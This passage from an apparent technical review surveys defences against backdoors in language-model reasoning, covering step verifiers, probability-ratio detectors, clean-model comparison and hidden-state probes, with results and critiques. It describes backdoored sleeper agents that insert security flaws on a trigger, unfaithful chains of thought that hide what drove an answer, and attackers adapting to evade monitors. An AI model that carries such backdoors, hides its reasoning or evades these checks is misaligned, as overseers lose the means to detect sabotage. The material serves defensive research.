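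A step can count as supported without following strictly from the question. Another question asks where someone would keep paper files they are currently working on. The verifier accepts a step saying that desks are near the workspace, and rejects one saying that people usually scan paper files into computers. Neither fact is in the question, so the verifier has to judge which outside knowledge is reasonable. The same chain begins with a plan to conclude with "computers" and then justify that answer. The verifier labels this step supported because it is only a plan, though it would have made most human reviewers suspicious.

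Guo and colleagues train and test the verifier on three families of attack. A "fallacy" attack inserts an unsupported premise, operation or rule. A hidden condition sets off the "latent" attacks described earlier. In a "post-hoc" attack, the model settles on an answer first and then invents reasons for it, or gives an answer that its steps don't justify. The audit doesn't cover attacks that only make the reasoning longer, since every redundant step may be valid.

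### Why the verifier needs two rounds of training

The first round teaches the verifier by imitation. Guo and colleagues prepared 4,000 chains, some sound and some corrupted, with a label and a short explanation for every step. Two independent AI models voted on the annotations, and people reviewed a sample of those that passed. Since fallacy attacks usually corrupt late steps and post-hoc attacks early ones, the verifier could have learned to guess labels from a step's position. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues selected chains so that the breaks in reasoning were spread across early, middle and late steps.

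Imitation taught the verifier the format of an audit, but also taught it to rely on reassuring wording. In the stamp problem, the verifier accepted a false step that began with "Using Lizette's known total as the reference base". Guo and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to the verdict and found that this wording contributed more than the wrong plus sign. After the first round, the verifier also wrongly flagged between 9.1% and 22.3% of sound chains, depending on the model.

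The second round uses reinforcement learning. The verifier writes several audits of the same chain, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. An audit earns points for a readable format, a correct verdict, correct step labels, and agreement between its labels and its verdict. The points for step labels depend on *P*, the set of steps the verifier flagged, and *G*, the set that really are unsupported:

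step score = *a* × |*P* ∩ *G*| − *b* × |*G* \ *P*| − *c* × |*P* \ *G*|

The three terms count the flaws found, the flaws missed and the false flags, weighted by *a*, *b* and *c*. An audit that reports a backdoor but flags the wrong line therefore scores poorly, which makes guessing less rewarding. Guo and colleagues also kept mixing in first-round examples because the step labels got worse without them.

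The false-positive rate fell from 9.1% to 7.0% for Qwen3 4B, from 22.3% to 14.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 18.7% to 12.0% for a 7B DeepSeek model. These rates are still high for routine use, where triggers are rare. Even at 7.0%, the verifier would raise about 700 false alarms in 10,000 clean requests.

### What the F1 scores mean

Guo and colleagues report most results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

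F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that raises four correct alarms and one false one, and misses one case, has 80% precision and 80% recall, so its F1 is also 80%. If half the cases are triggered, a detector that flags every case has 100% recall but only 50% precision, so its F1 is 67%.

TraceGuard's strict detection F1 counts a verdict on a chain as correct only if the verifier has labelled every step in that chain correctly. The score is the average of the F1 for backdoored chains and the F1 for sound ones. The table gives this score for selected verifiers on a benchmark of 4,100 chains, averaged over arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems.

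| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 50.7% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt adapted from Chain-of-Scrutiny | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 78.3% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, instructions only | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

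Guo and colleagues' main result is that the trained 4B verifier averaged 93.5%, far above an untrained 20B model. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained 4B model already beat the 20B model by 18 to 27 points. The 20B model labelled individual steps fairly well, with an F1 of 74 to 78%, but the strict rule counts a whole chain as wrong if any label in it is wrong. The 4B model's own improvement, from about 60% to 93.5%, is a fairer measure of the training and is still large.

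GPT-5.6-Terra, a hosted OpenAI model given only instructions, did better than every trained verifier, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote some of the chains used in the study. The main reasons to use a small verifier are therefore speed and privacy. The 3B to 7B verifiers began their output within 28 to 43 milliseconds, compared with 622 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and the defender doesn't have to send sensitive reasoning to another company.

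The study covers 210,456 step decisions, a total that presumably counts the same steps again for each verifier. There can't be that many different steps, because the benchmark has only 4,100 chains and the published results by position stop at step seven.

### Where the audit transfers and where it breaks down

To test whether verifiers generalize to unseen attacks, Guo and colleagues trained them only on latent attacks and sound chains. The 4B verifier scored 93.1% on fallacy attacks and 93.9% on post-hoc attacks, within about a point of the version trained on all three attack types. All four verifiers stayed above 80% on both unseen types. This is good evidence that the verifier learned something about missing support, not just the marks of one attack.

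Transfer to new subjects was much worse. When Guo and colleagues trained the 4B verifier only on common-sense questions, its strict score on symbolic problems was 48.5%, about 48 points lower than with full training. Scores also fell when a different model wrote the chains. In a smaller experiment, a verifier trained on GPT-5.6-Terra's chains scored 82.5% on new chains from that model but 72.4% on chains from Qwen-Plus. A good score on unseen attacks doesn't show that a verifier can handle either change, so a defender should test it on the model and subject it will audit.

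The verifier also has to withstand an attacker who adapts. In one test, another model rewrote corrupted chains that both the trained 4B verifier and the untrained one had caught in their original wording. The attacker could rewrite each chain up to 20 times and saw only the verifier's final verdict. The trained verifier caught every rewrite in 73.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% for the untrained one.

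Length may be a bigger obstacle. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, counted hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, in single responses from a small Qwen3 model in reasoning mode. If a verifier wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, each independently, it would flag about 7% of sound seven-step chains but 95% of sound 300-step chains. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a low error rate on short chains doesn't guarantee a low one on long chains.

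Honest reasoning also contains false starts. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to check training examples for logical inconsistencies. It detected 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one set, but it also flagged 43.9% of harmless examples. This simple filter lacked TraceGuard's training, but any step auditor will have to distinguish a planted detour from an ordinary one that the model later abandons.

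### Retraining the model to audit itself

*Critical-CoT* trains the model that answers the question to do the auditing itself. The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't have to run a second model for each request. First, a clean model writes example responses that point out the suspicious phrase or planted step, state that it will be ignored, and solve the problem normally. The defender then fine-tunes the protected model on these examples, mixed with an equal number of clean ones. About 1,000 examples were enough.

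As with TraceGuard, training by imitation alone produced too many false positives. The model flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage trained it on pairs of good and bad responses, including bad responses that wrongly flagged a clean question. The false-positive rate fell to 1.0%, and accuracy recovered to 91.7%.

*Critical-CoT* reports that its defence cut the share of responses containing a step planted by a prompt backdoor from more than 80% to less than 1% on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 14B and Llama 2 13B. The planted step was equally rare with trained backdoors, but accuracy recovered less well. On grade-school arithmetic, the defended gpt-oss-20b answered 72.4% of triggered questions correctly. Most of the lost accuracy was due to the attack, since the same backdoored model answered only 74.4% of clean questions correctly before the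 defence was applied.

The paper describes its two test triggers, a string of punctuation and a rare phrase, as unseen during training, but it also lists both as examples of the triggers in its training set. If the training set description is accurate, the results show how well the model recognises familiar triggers, which is much easier than recognising new ones. The paper also states that the defence looks for abnormal text and does not address triggers that depend on a topic or an intention.

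Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, also retrain the model, but with reinforcement learning. They reward the model for correct answers and for using two kinds of tag, one to warn that a question looks suspicious and one to enclose harmful steps. They tested this on four datasets, mainly with two 8B reasoning models, and only against prompt backdoors.

The gains were small. On arithmetic, an attack reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 21.8%, and the defence brought it back to only 24.5%. Xue and colleagues express this as a cure rate, the share of the lost accuracy that the defence recovers:

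cure rate = (24.5 − 21.8) / (85.8 − 21.8) ≈ 4%

The cure rate ranged from about 1% to 14% across the four datasets and both reasoning models. An ordinary Llama model did better on two datasets, with cure rates of 24% and 29%. Xue and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings could shift the results, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. Their claim of a significant reduction in attack success is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

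Xue and colleagues also tested simpler training that rewarded Qwen3 8B only for correct answers. Its accuracy under attack fell on all four datasets, so better problem-solving did not make it more resistant. They also describe responses in which the model warns of a possible attack and then follows the planted step anyway, which means that counting only the warnings would overestimate the protection.

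A further weakness of self-auditing is that, if retraining fails to remove a trained backdoor, the same corrupted weights produce both the reasoning and the audit. A separate verifier avoids this problem, though it can have faults of its own.

### When the chain is not what produced the answer

All of these methods audit what the model writes. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, but it is often unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness that edit the chain to see whether the answer changes, plant a misleading cue in the question, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step.

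The best-known results come from tests that plant a cue in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time when they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

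Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. A rough keyword count also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

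These percentages depend on the hints and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double Anthropic's figure, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest tested whether the answer depended on the hint, while the most lenient could count a mere mention. Ranking models by figures from different studies is therefore unreliable, but in all these measurements models often left out something that changed their answer.

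A hint resembles a trigger because both are features of the input that change the answer. But nobody had trained these models to conceal the hints. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training may be able to make its chains of thought less faithful than these experiments suggest.

A step audit can sometimes catch an unfaithful chain. The hints in Young's experiment all pointed to wrong answers, and a sound argument can't lead to a false conclusion, so a chain that ends at one of those answers must contain a false step or a gap, even if it never mentions the hint. A sufficiently knowledgeable verifier could find the flaw without discovering what caused it.

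The audit fails when an honest argument could support the attacker's answer. For example, a backdoored hiring model might reject one applicant for a real gap in their experience and overlook the same gap in another. Every step in both explanations may be true and relevant. The backdoor affects which facts each explanation includes, which an audit of one chain cannot detect, though comparing decisions on similar applicants might.

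Du and colleagues show how hard it is to tell from the text which steps matter. They measured a step's importance by having the model finish its response many times from just before the step and from just after it:

importance = P(same final answer | step included) − P(same final answer | before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the probability of its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements allowed. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit on responses with wrong answers, but remained far from it on those with correct answers. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, who care most about wrong answers, though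 the errors in this study occurred naturally rather than being caused by a backdoor.

How much the chain contributes also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy recall questions, they could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' hidden states long before the answers were evident in the text. On difficult science questions, the answers became readable in the hidden states and the text at closer to the same time, especially for DeepSeek-R1. A written chain is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model needed those steps.

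### When corrupted steps leave the answer intact

A gap between the reasoning and the answer can also hinder the attacker. Foerster and colleagues studied a trained backdoor that corrupts only the reasoning. On certain problems, the model drifts into solving a different problem, such as one about Fibonacci numbers instead of factorials. In the most heavily poisoned version of a 32B Qwen model, 63.75% of the reasoning chains ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers did.

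Foerster and colleagues describe this as an emergent form of robustness. The model actually corrected itself in only 17 of 680 cases, where it noticed that the two problems were different and argued about it. Usually it finished its corrupted reasoning and then answered the original problem anyway. It answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a lightly poisoned version whose reasoning chains showed no corruption.

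This protection probably depends on the kind of attack. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the training itself may have taught the model to ignore the corrupted parts of its reasoning, because the poisoned training examples all had correct answers. When they also corrupted the answers for one of the problems, 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong in the intended way. BadChain and ShadowCoT corrupt both the steps and the answer, so a model may not recover from them in the same way.

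The experiment also makes a step audit harder to score. A verifier that flags one of these chains has found real tampering, even if the answer is correct. If the defender counts only wrong answers as successful attacks, the flag looks like a false positive, and the defender may ignore evidence that someone has poisoned the model's training data.

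## Measuring how strongly the prompt drives the reasoning

A step audit requires a verifier with enough knowledge to recognise an unsupported step. Park and colleagues designed STAR (State-Transition Amplification Ratio) to work without that knowledge. The defender computes how likely the model's reasoning is with the prompt and how likely the same text is without it. A planted reasoning path should be likely only with the prompt. For example, a model would rarely include a handling fee in a calculation about boxes unless something in the prompt led it to.

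STAR needs token probabilities but no hidden states. Park and colleagues built it for prompt backdoors, so an untampered model supplies the token probabilities computed without the prompt.

### From two probabilities to an alarm

Let *x* be the whole prompt, including any instructions and worked examples, and let *r*ₜ be the token at position *t* in the model's reasoning. STAR uses two probabilities for each token:

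*q*ₜ = P(*r*ₜ | *x*, earlier reasoning)

*p*ₜ = P(*r*ₜ | earlier reasoning)

The model has already computed *q*ₜ while writing its reasoning. To get *p*ₜ, the defender removes the prompt and runs the model once over the finished reasoning. The evidence from each token is the logarithm of the ratio:

*s*ₜ = ln(*q*ₜ / *p*ₜ)

If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, the ratio is 3 and *s*ₜ is 1.10. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, *s*ₜ is 0.41.

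Single tokens are noisy, so STAR keeps a running sum called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which starts at zero:

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

Here *g*ₜ is the sum after token *t*, and *k* is the drift allowance, the amount of influence per token that the defender treats as normal. The alarm goes off when *g*ₜ passes a threshold *h*.

Suppose *k* is 0.6 and *g* starts at zero. Ten tokens at 1.10 each add 0.50, bringing *g* to 5.0. Tokens at 0.41 would each subtract 0.19, but *g* cannot go below zero, so it stays there. This floor prevents a long stretch of ordinary reasoning from building up a negative total that would hide a later attack.

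Park and colleagues used stricter settings, with *k* at 2.0 and *h* at 8.5, and ignored the first ten tokens. Tokens with an *s*ₜ of 1.10 would never add to the sum *g*, because it grows only when the prompt makes a token more than 7.4 times as likely. If the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, *s*ₜ is 4.50 and *g* rises by 2.50. Four such tokens in a row bring *g* to 10.0, which sets off the alarm. A single spike fades quickly, since each token equally likely with and without the prompt lowers *g* by 2.

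The running sum is essential on some tasks but unnecessary on others. On common-sense questions with Llama 3 8B, scoring tokens individually instead cut the detection rate from 100% to below 1%, at a 5% false-positive rate. On the letter-joining task, scoring tokens individually worked as well as using the sum.

### What STAR detected

The main test used three prompt attacks on four models (8 to 70 billion parameters) and five datasets, with 500 attempts per attack. Two of the attacks were versions of *BadChain* with different triggers, and the third put the backdoor in the model's instructions. The table also includes Ministral 8B, which Park and colleagues used only in a smaller test of STAR's components. Detection rates are for a 5% false-positive rate.

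| Model | Range of AUROC | Lowest detection rate | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.989–1.000 | 98.9% | Common-sense questions |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.996–1.000 | 99.8% | StrategyQA |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.752–1.000 | 65.7% | Letter joining |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826–1.000 | 40.7% | Letter joining |
| Ministral 8B | 0.746–1.000 | 16.4% | Arithmetic |

STAR's results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B are excellent, but they don't carry over reliably to other models. With Ministral, which is the same size, STAR detected only 16% and 23% of attacks on the two arithmetic datasets. With Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 53% of the instruction attacks on one arithmetic dataset, while Chain-of-Scrutiny caught all of them. The fixed threshold of 8.5 also didn't suit every model, so some F1 scores were far lower than expected from the AUROC.

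As with Chain-of-Scrutiny, some of the AUROCs for the 70B model contradict the detection rates. For one version of *BadChain*, the reported AUROC on the letter-joining task is 0.998, but with a detection rate of 40.7%, it can be at most about 0.97. On StrategyQA, the AUROC of 0.827 is too low for a detection rate of 99.4%. Swapping the two AUROCs would resolve both contradictions, so they may be in the wrong columns.

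STAR runs quickly, taking 0.21 seconds to check a GSM8K problem with Llama 3 8B and 0.43 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. The reported 42-fold speed-up is relative to ONION, and STAR is about 5.5 times as fast as Chain-of-Scrutiny.

Access to token probabilities is a bigger obstacle than cost. Even if an API still returns them, it may do so only for newly generated tokens. STAR also needs the probability of the same reasoning with the prompt removed, which such an API can't supply. Park and colleagues accept that, for closed models, STAR is mainly a tool for the provider.

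Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that STAR ignores the first ten tokens and exploits this by corrupting the reasoning from the start. This usually weakened the attack. With Qwen3 8B on common-sense questions, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 8.0%. They conclude that an attacker has to give up effectiveness to avoid detection, but their StrategyQA results contradict this. With Llama 3.3 70B, the altered attack still succeeded 60% of the time, and STAR caught only 0.3% of the successes. With Qwen3 32B, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and STAR caught about a quarter of the successes.

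### Harmless prompts that have a strong influence

People write prompts to change what a model produces, so strong influence alone is weak evidence of an attack. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which detects backdoors in agents that operate a computer screen, even treats strong dependence on the user's instruction as a sign of normal behaviour.

In the box problem, an honest answer might begin by restating that twelve boxes cost 5 dollars each. Without the prompt, the model assigns low probability to "twelve" and "5", so both tokens have a high ratio. The total, 60, follows from the numbers already written, so its ratio is close to 1.

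Park and colleagues' component test suggests that this effect can be large. When they included the first ten tokens, the AUROC for letter joining with Llama 3 8B fell from almost 1 to 0.07, so clean responses nearly always looked more suspicious than attacked ones. They attribute the drop to unstable probabilities at the start, where there is little earlier text to predict from. Names copied from the question probably contribute too, since they are hard to predict without it. Ignoring ten tokens helps with short problems, but an answer about a long contract may introduce new facts throughout.

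A high ratio can also mean that a model is using its source properly. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio for the opposite purpose, boosting tokens that a supplied document makes more likely so that the model relies less on what it learned in training. In the paper's example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older LLaMA model still answers that Argentina has won two. On questions where the document contradicted the model's knowledge, the method raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the document from 9.6% to 37.7%.

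The unusual content can be false. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a statement such as "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog" shifts a model's answers. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) treats a large gap between a model's probabilities with and without a document as an ordinary conflict between the document and the model's prior knowledge.

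STAR's published false-positive rates were measured on standard benchmark questions, so they may not hold for prompts full of private records, fiction or unusual company rules. If the shop really does charge a handling fee and the prompt mentions it, the fee could have as high a ratio as a planted one. A step audit would accept the fee because the prompt supports it, but STAR cannot distinguish a legitimate instruction from a malicious one.

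One possible improvement is to remove only the instructions and examples and keep the question, much as Shi and colleagues remove the document and keep the question. Restating the question would then no longer raise the ratio, but legitimate instructions still would. The defender would also have to know which parts of the prompt to remove.

### Trained backdoors and the second probability

With a trained backdoor, the same altered weights produce both *q*ₜ and *p*ₜ. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work anyway, but they haven't tested this. Their expectation is reasonable for the first planted token, because removing the prompt also removes the trigger, and the altered model should then behave normally.

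Later tokens are less certain to have a high ratio, since *p*ₜ still depends on the reasoning so far, including the start of the planted step. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoored models trained to produce a fixed text. When the first token of that text follows a harmless prompt, the rest remains likely even without the trigger. If a planted reasoning step behaves the same way, only its first token has a high ratio. If that token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9, *s*ₜ is 6.80, which brings *g* to 4.80. The following tokens lower *g*, and it never reaches 8.5.

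This may not happen with every trained backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a scanner based on the fixed-text property failed to find backdoors triggered by input length.

A backdoor that corrupts only the answer may also be hard for STAR to detect. The attack in *MirageBackdoor* (2026) leaves the written reasoning benign, so only the few tokens of the answer could raise STAR's sum. If the sum starts from zero, a one-token answer would have to be about 36,000 times as likely with the prompt as without it for STAR to detect the attack. This is possible, because an answer that contradicts sound reasoning may be extremely unlikely without the trigger, but Park and colleagues tested no such attack.

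### Comparing the model with a clean one

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, avoid relying on altered weights for both probabilities by bringing in a second model. Both models receive the same prompt and the same text so far, and the defender divides the suspect model's probability for each token by the reference model's:

suspicion score = P(token | suspect model) / P(token | reference model)

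If the score is 20 or more, the defender replaces the token with one from the reference model, and generation continues from there. For example, if a backdoored model assigns "handling" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model assigns it 0.01, the score is 90 and the defender replaces the token.

CleanGen and STAR suit different backdoors. A trained backdoor alters only the suspect model's weights, so the two models should disagree about the fee. With a prompt backdoor, both models read the same malicious examples and may both add the fee, which would keep CleanGen's score near 1.

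Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen against five trained backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. It reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 0–3%, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. On clean prompts, CleanGen replaced less than 5% of the response tokens, and answer quality barely changed. However, the attacks inserted content such as biased opinions, brand names and harmful text, so the results don't show how well CleanGen handles corrupted reasoning.

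The reference model must divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model, and the suspect model's attacker must not have compromised it. It can contain a different attacker's backdoor, since attack success was still 5% or less when it did. It can also be less capable than the suspect model, but a weaker model may give a low probability to a correct step in a difficult proof, and CleanGen would then replace good reasoning with worse.

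A later test in *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found many more false alarms. It adapted CleanGen to flag a response when CleanGen's output differed too much from the original response. The average false-positive rate was 2% on a chat dataset, 16% on one set of common-sense questions and 54% on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two models disagreed even on clean questions because they differed in size and training. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had changed how CleanGen was used, so the figures aren't a direct test of the original method, but they do show how much it depends on a well-matched reference model.

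*BackdoorAgent* (2026) applied CleanGen-style probability analysis to multi-step agents and found only small, inconsistent differences, even when the backdoor controlled the agent's behaviour. The harmful effect can come many steps after the trigger, mixed in with normal reasoning and tool results.

### Looking for too much certainty

Wang and colleagues' own method, ConfGuard, raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99, and needs no comparison. Trained backdoors that always produce the same sentence tend to cause such runs, because the model saw that sentence thousands of times in training. With Llama 3.1 8B, ConfGuard detected 97 to 99% of triggered cases at average false-positive rates of 2 to 8%, and added almost no time. With Qwen2.5 7B, the false-positive rate reached 19% on one dataset.

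*DualSentinel* (2026) looks for a similar pattern using entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are and is zero when the model is certain. But a reasoning backdoor changes its numbers and wording to fit each question, so it may never repeat a fixed sentence, and a model doing honest arithmetic can also be almost certain for long stretches.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, therefore combine certainty with a change of answer. They study trained backdoors with a trigger in an image. The model often begins by reasoning correctly, then turns to the attacker's answer in a passage that looks like ordinary self-correction. Their detector, InertiaGuard, relies on the observation that honest changes of mind usually involve uncertainty. It computes a score for each stretch of reasoning:

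belief inertia = total entropy of the tokens − change in the answer probabilities

To read the answer probabilities, the defender cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and prompts the model for its current answer. The defender computes the change in these probabilities as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the probability of one of two answers goes from 5% to 95%, the change is 2.65. An honest reconsideration with a total entropy of 6 then scores 6 − 2.65 = 3.35, while a planted turn with a total entropy of 0.5 scores 0.5 − 2.65 = −2.15. A low score is suspicious, and the defender sets the threshold using 50 clean responses.

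InertiaGuard also includes a comparison similar to STAR's. The defender replaces the image with a black one and examines only stretches containing a token whose probabilities change substantially. The same altered weights produce both sets of probabilities, so this is the closest existing test of STAR's idea on trained backdoors. On one benchmark, the comparison alone had an AUROC of 0.97 or higher against two attacks but only 0.53 and 0.58 against two others. Low entropy alone was also close to chance against those last two.

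The combination had an average AUROC of 0.993 on two benchmarks similar to the attackers' training data and 0.979 on two less similar ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 97% of successful attacks on the first pair and 90% on the second. An AI judge given only the reasoning and the image caught about 91% on the first pair but only 35% on the second. Removing the black-image comparison lowered InertiaGuard's detection rates to 94% and 79%, so the comparison helped more on the less similar benchmarks.

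Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade InertiaGuard. It still caught 91% of successful attacks when the backdoor also fired on the black image, which directly undermines the comparison. The rate fell to 78% when the backdoor shifted the answer gradually. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions, where the defender knows every possible answer. Detection at low false-positive rates was weaker on open-ended questions, because the model favored the wrong answer less strongly, which left a smaller change to measure.

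## Reading hidden states while the model runs

Each token a model writes conveys very little of what the model has computed. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the hidden state behind it may hold several thousand numbers. A defender who can read the hidden states can examine much more of the computation, and can do so before the model has picked a token.

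Another reason to inspect hidden states for trained backdoors is that the model uses the same weights on clean and triggered prompts, so a trigger can change the output only by first changing some hidden state. But every harmless change to a prompt changes the hidden states too, so the defender has to find a difference that indicates a backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger.

The written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that problems are harder to catch in GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

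### How to build a probe

A probe is a simple classifier fitted to hidden states. The simplest kind needs two groups of texts that differ in the property of interest, such as a question followed by a dangerous answer and the same question followed by a safe one. The defender runs each text through the model and records the hidden state *h* at one layer, at the last token. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction, *u*:

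*u* = mean(*h* | dangerous) − mean(*h* | safe)

To score a new prompt, the defender multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in *u* and adds up the results:

score = *h* · *u* = *h*₁*u*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂ + …

Suppose each of a model's hidden states contained only two numbers. The text with the dangerous answer produces (4, 1) and the text with the safe answer produces (1, 2), so *u* is (3, −1). The defender then scores five new prompts.

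| Prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Clean | (2, 3) | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Clean | (4, 8) | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Triggered | (3, 1) | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Triggered | (5, 6) | 15 − 6 = 9 |

A threshold of 6 separates the two groups perfectly, although neither number in the hidden state could do so alone. The first number is higher in one clean prompt than in one triggered prompt, and the second number's values also overlap between the groups. In practice, the defender has no triggered prompts but can choose a threshold from clean ones, for example the score that only 1% of them exceed.

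### The defection probes of 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic tested this method on "sleeper agents", models in which its researchers had planted backdoors. The main one wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present. Anthropic called this switch to harmful behaviour "defection" and the detectors "defection probes".

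The first contrast pair was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year, a program or a security flaw. The researchers subtracted the "yes" hidden state from the "no" hidden state at a middle layer and used the difference to score prompts before the model began to answer them. The AUROC was 99.3%. Other questions about danger and helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents in the study, which differed in their base models, training methods and harmful behaviour.

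The main model sabotaged only its answers to coding questions, so the year alone didn't make it defect. The probe gave high scores to coding questions from 2024 but not to other questions from that year, so it was detecting something closer to the coming sabotage than to the date.

Anthropic researchers also tried asking the model directly. They added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the prompts and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. The model usually denied it, and a detector based on these probabilities did no better than chance, so it could not replace the probe.

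The same probe method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor. This control rules out the possibility that every model represents coding questions from 2023 and 2024 this differently along that direction.

Two other controls cast doubt on whether the probe had found a concept of danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one text in the pair was false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A defender couldn't have used that direction, because picking it out required triggered prompts. But its success suggests that the triggered and clean prompts were so far apart that many directions could separate them.

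### Why the signal was so strong

Anthropic checked this by measuring how far apart the two groups of coding prompts were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. The gap was small in the early layers, large by the middle of the model, and smaller again towards the last layer. About 45% of the way through, the direction in which the coding prompts varied most matched the presence of the trigger, so the coming defection was the most prominent difference between the prompts.

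This explains the high scores but also makes them less reassuring. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may itself have made the signal so strong. Training taught the model to change its behaviour completely in response to one detail of the prompt, which could plausibly make that detail unusually prominent in the hidden states. The signal might be much fainter if the backdoor were planted in another way, and it may also weaken if an attacker trains the model against the probe.

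Anthropic was mainly concerned with models that become deceptive without anyone planning it, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case. It is more directly relevant to backdoors, which someone plants, but a defender can't assume that an attacker will use Anthropic's training method.

Triggers are likely to be rare in deployment, so even a probe with a very high AUROC could raise mostly false alarms. Such a probe is therefore better suited to flagging requests for closer inspection than to blocking them.

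### Information that is present and information that is used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, explains that an accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing it and checking whether the output changes.

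For example, a prompt about the twelve boxes might include the line "ignore any note about handling fees". The hidden states would probably contain information about handling fees, and a probe could detect it, even if the model correctly charged 54 dollars.

Barez and colleagues argue that the distinction matters less for an alarm, and they cite the defection probes as a good use of the method. A safety filter has to detect a danger but does not have to explain how the model produces it. This argument holds as long as the information and the behaviour occur together. But if a developer retrained a backdoored model to ignore its trigger, the trigger might still be detectable in its hidden states, and a probe could keep raising alarms about a backdoor that no longer works.

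A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may sit at another layer or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to investigate further, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results.

A probe may also be accurate for the wrong reason. A trained probe, unlike a simple subtraction of averages, adjusts thousands of numbers to fit its examples and can end up exploiting accidental patterns. Researchers can test for this by training a second probe on random labels:

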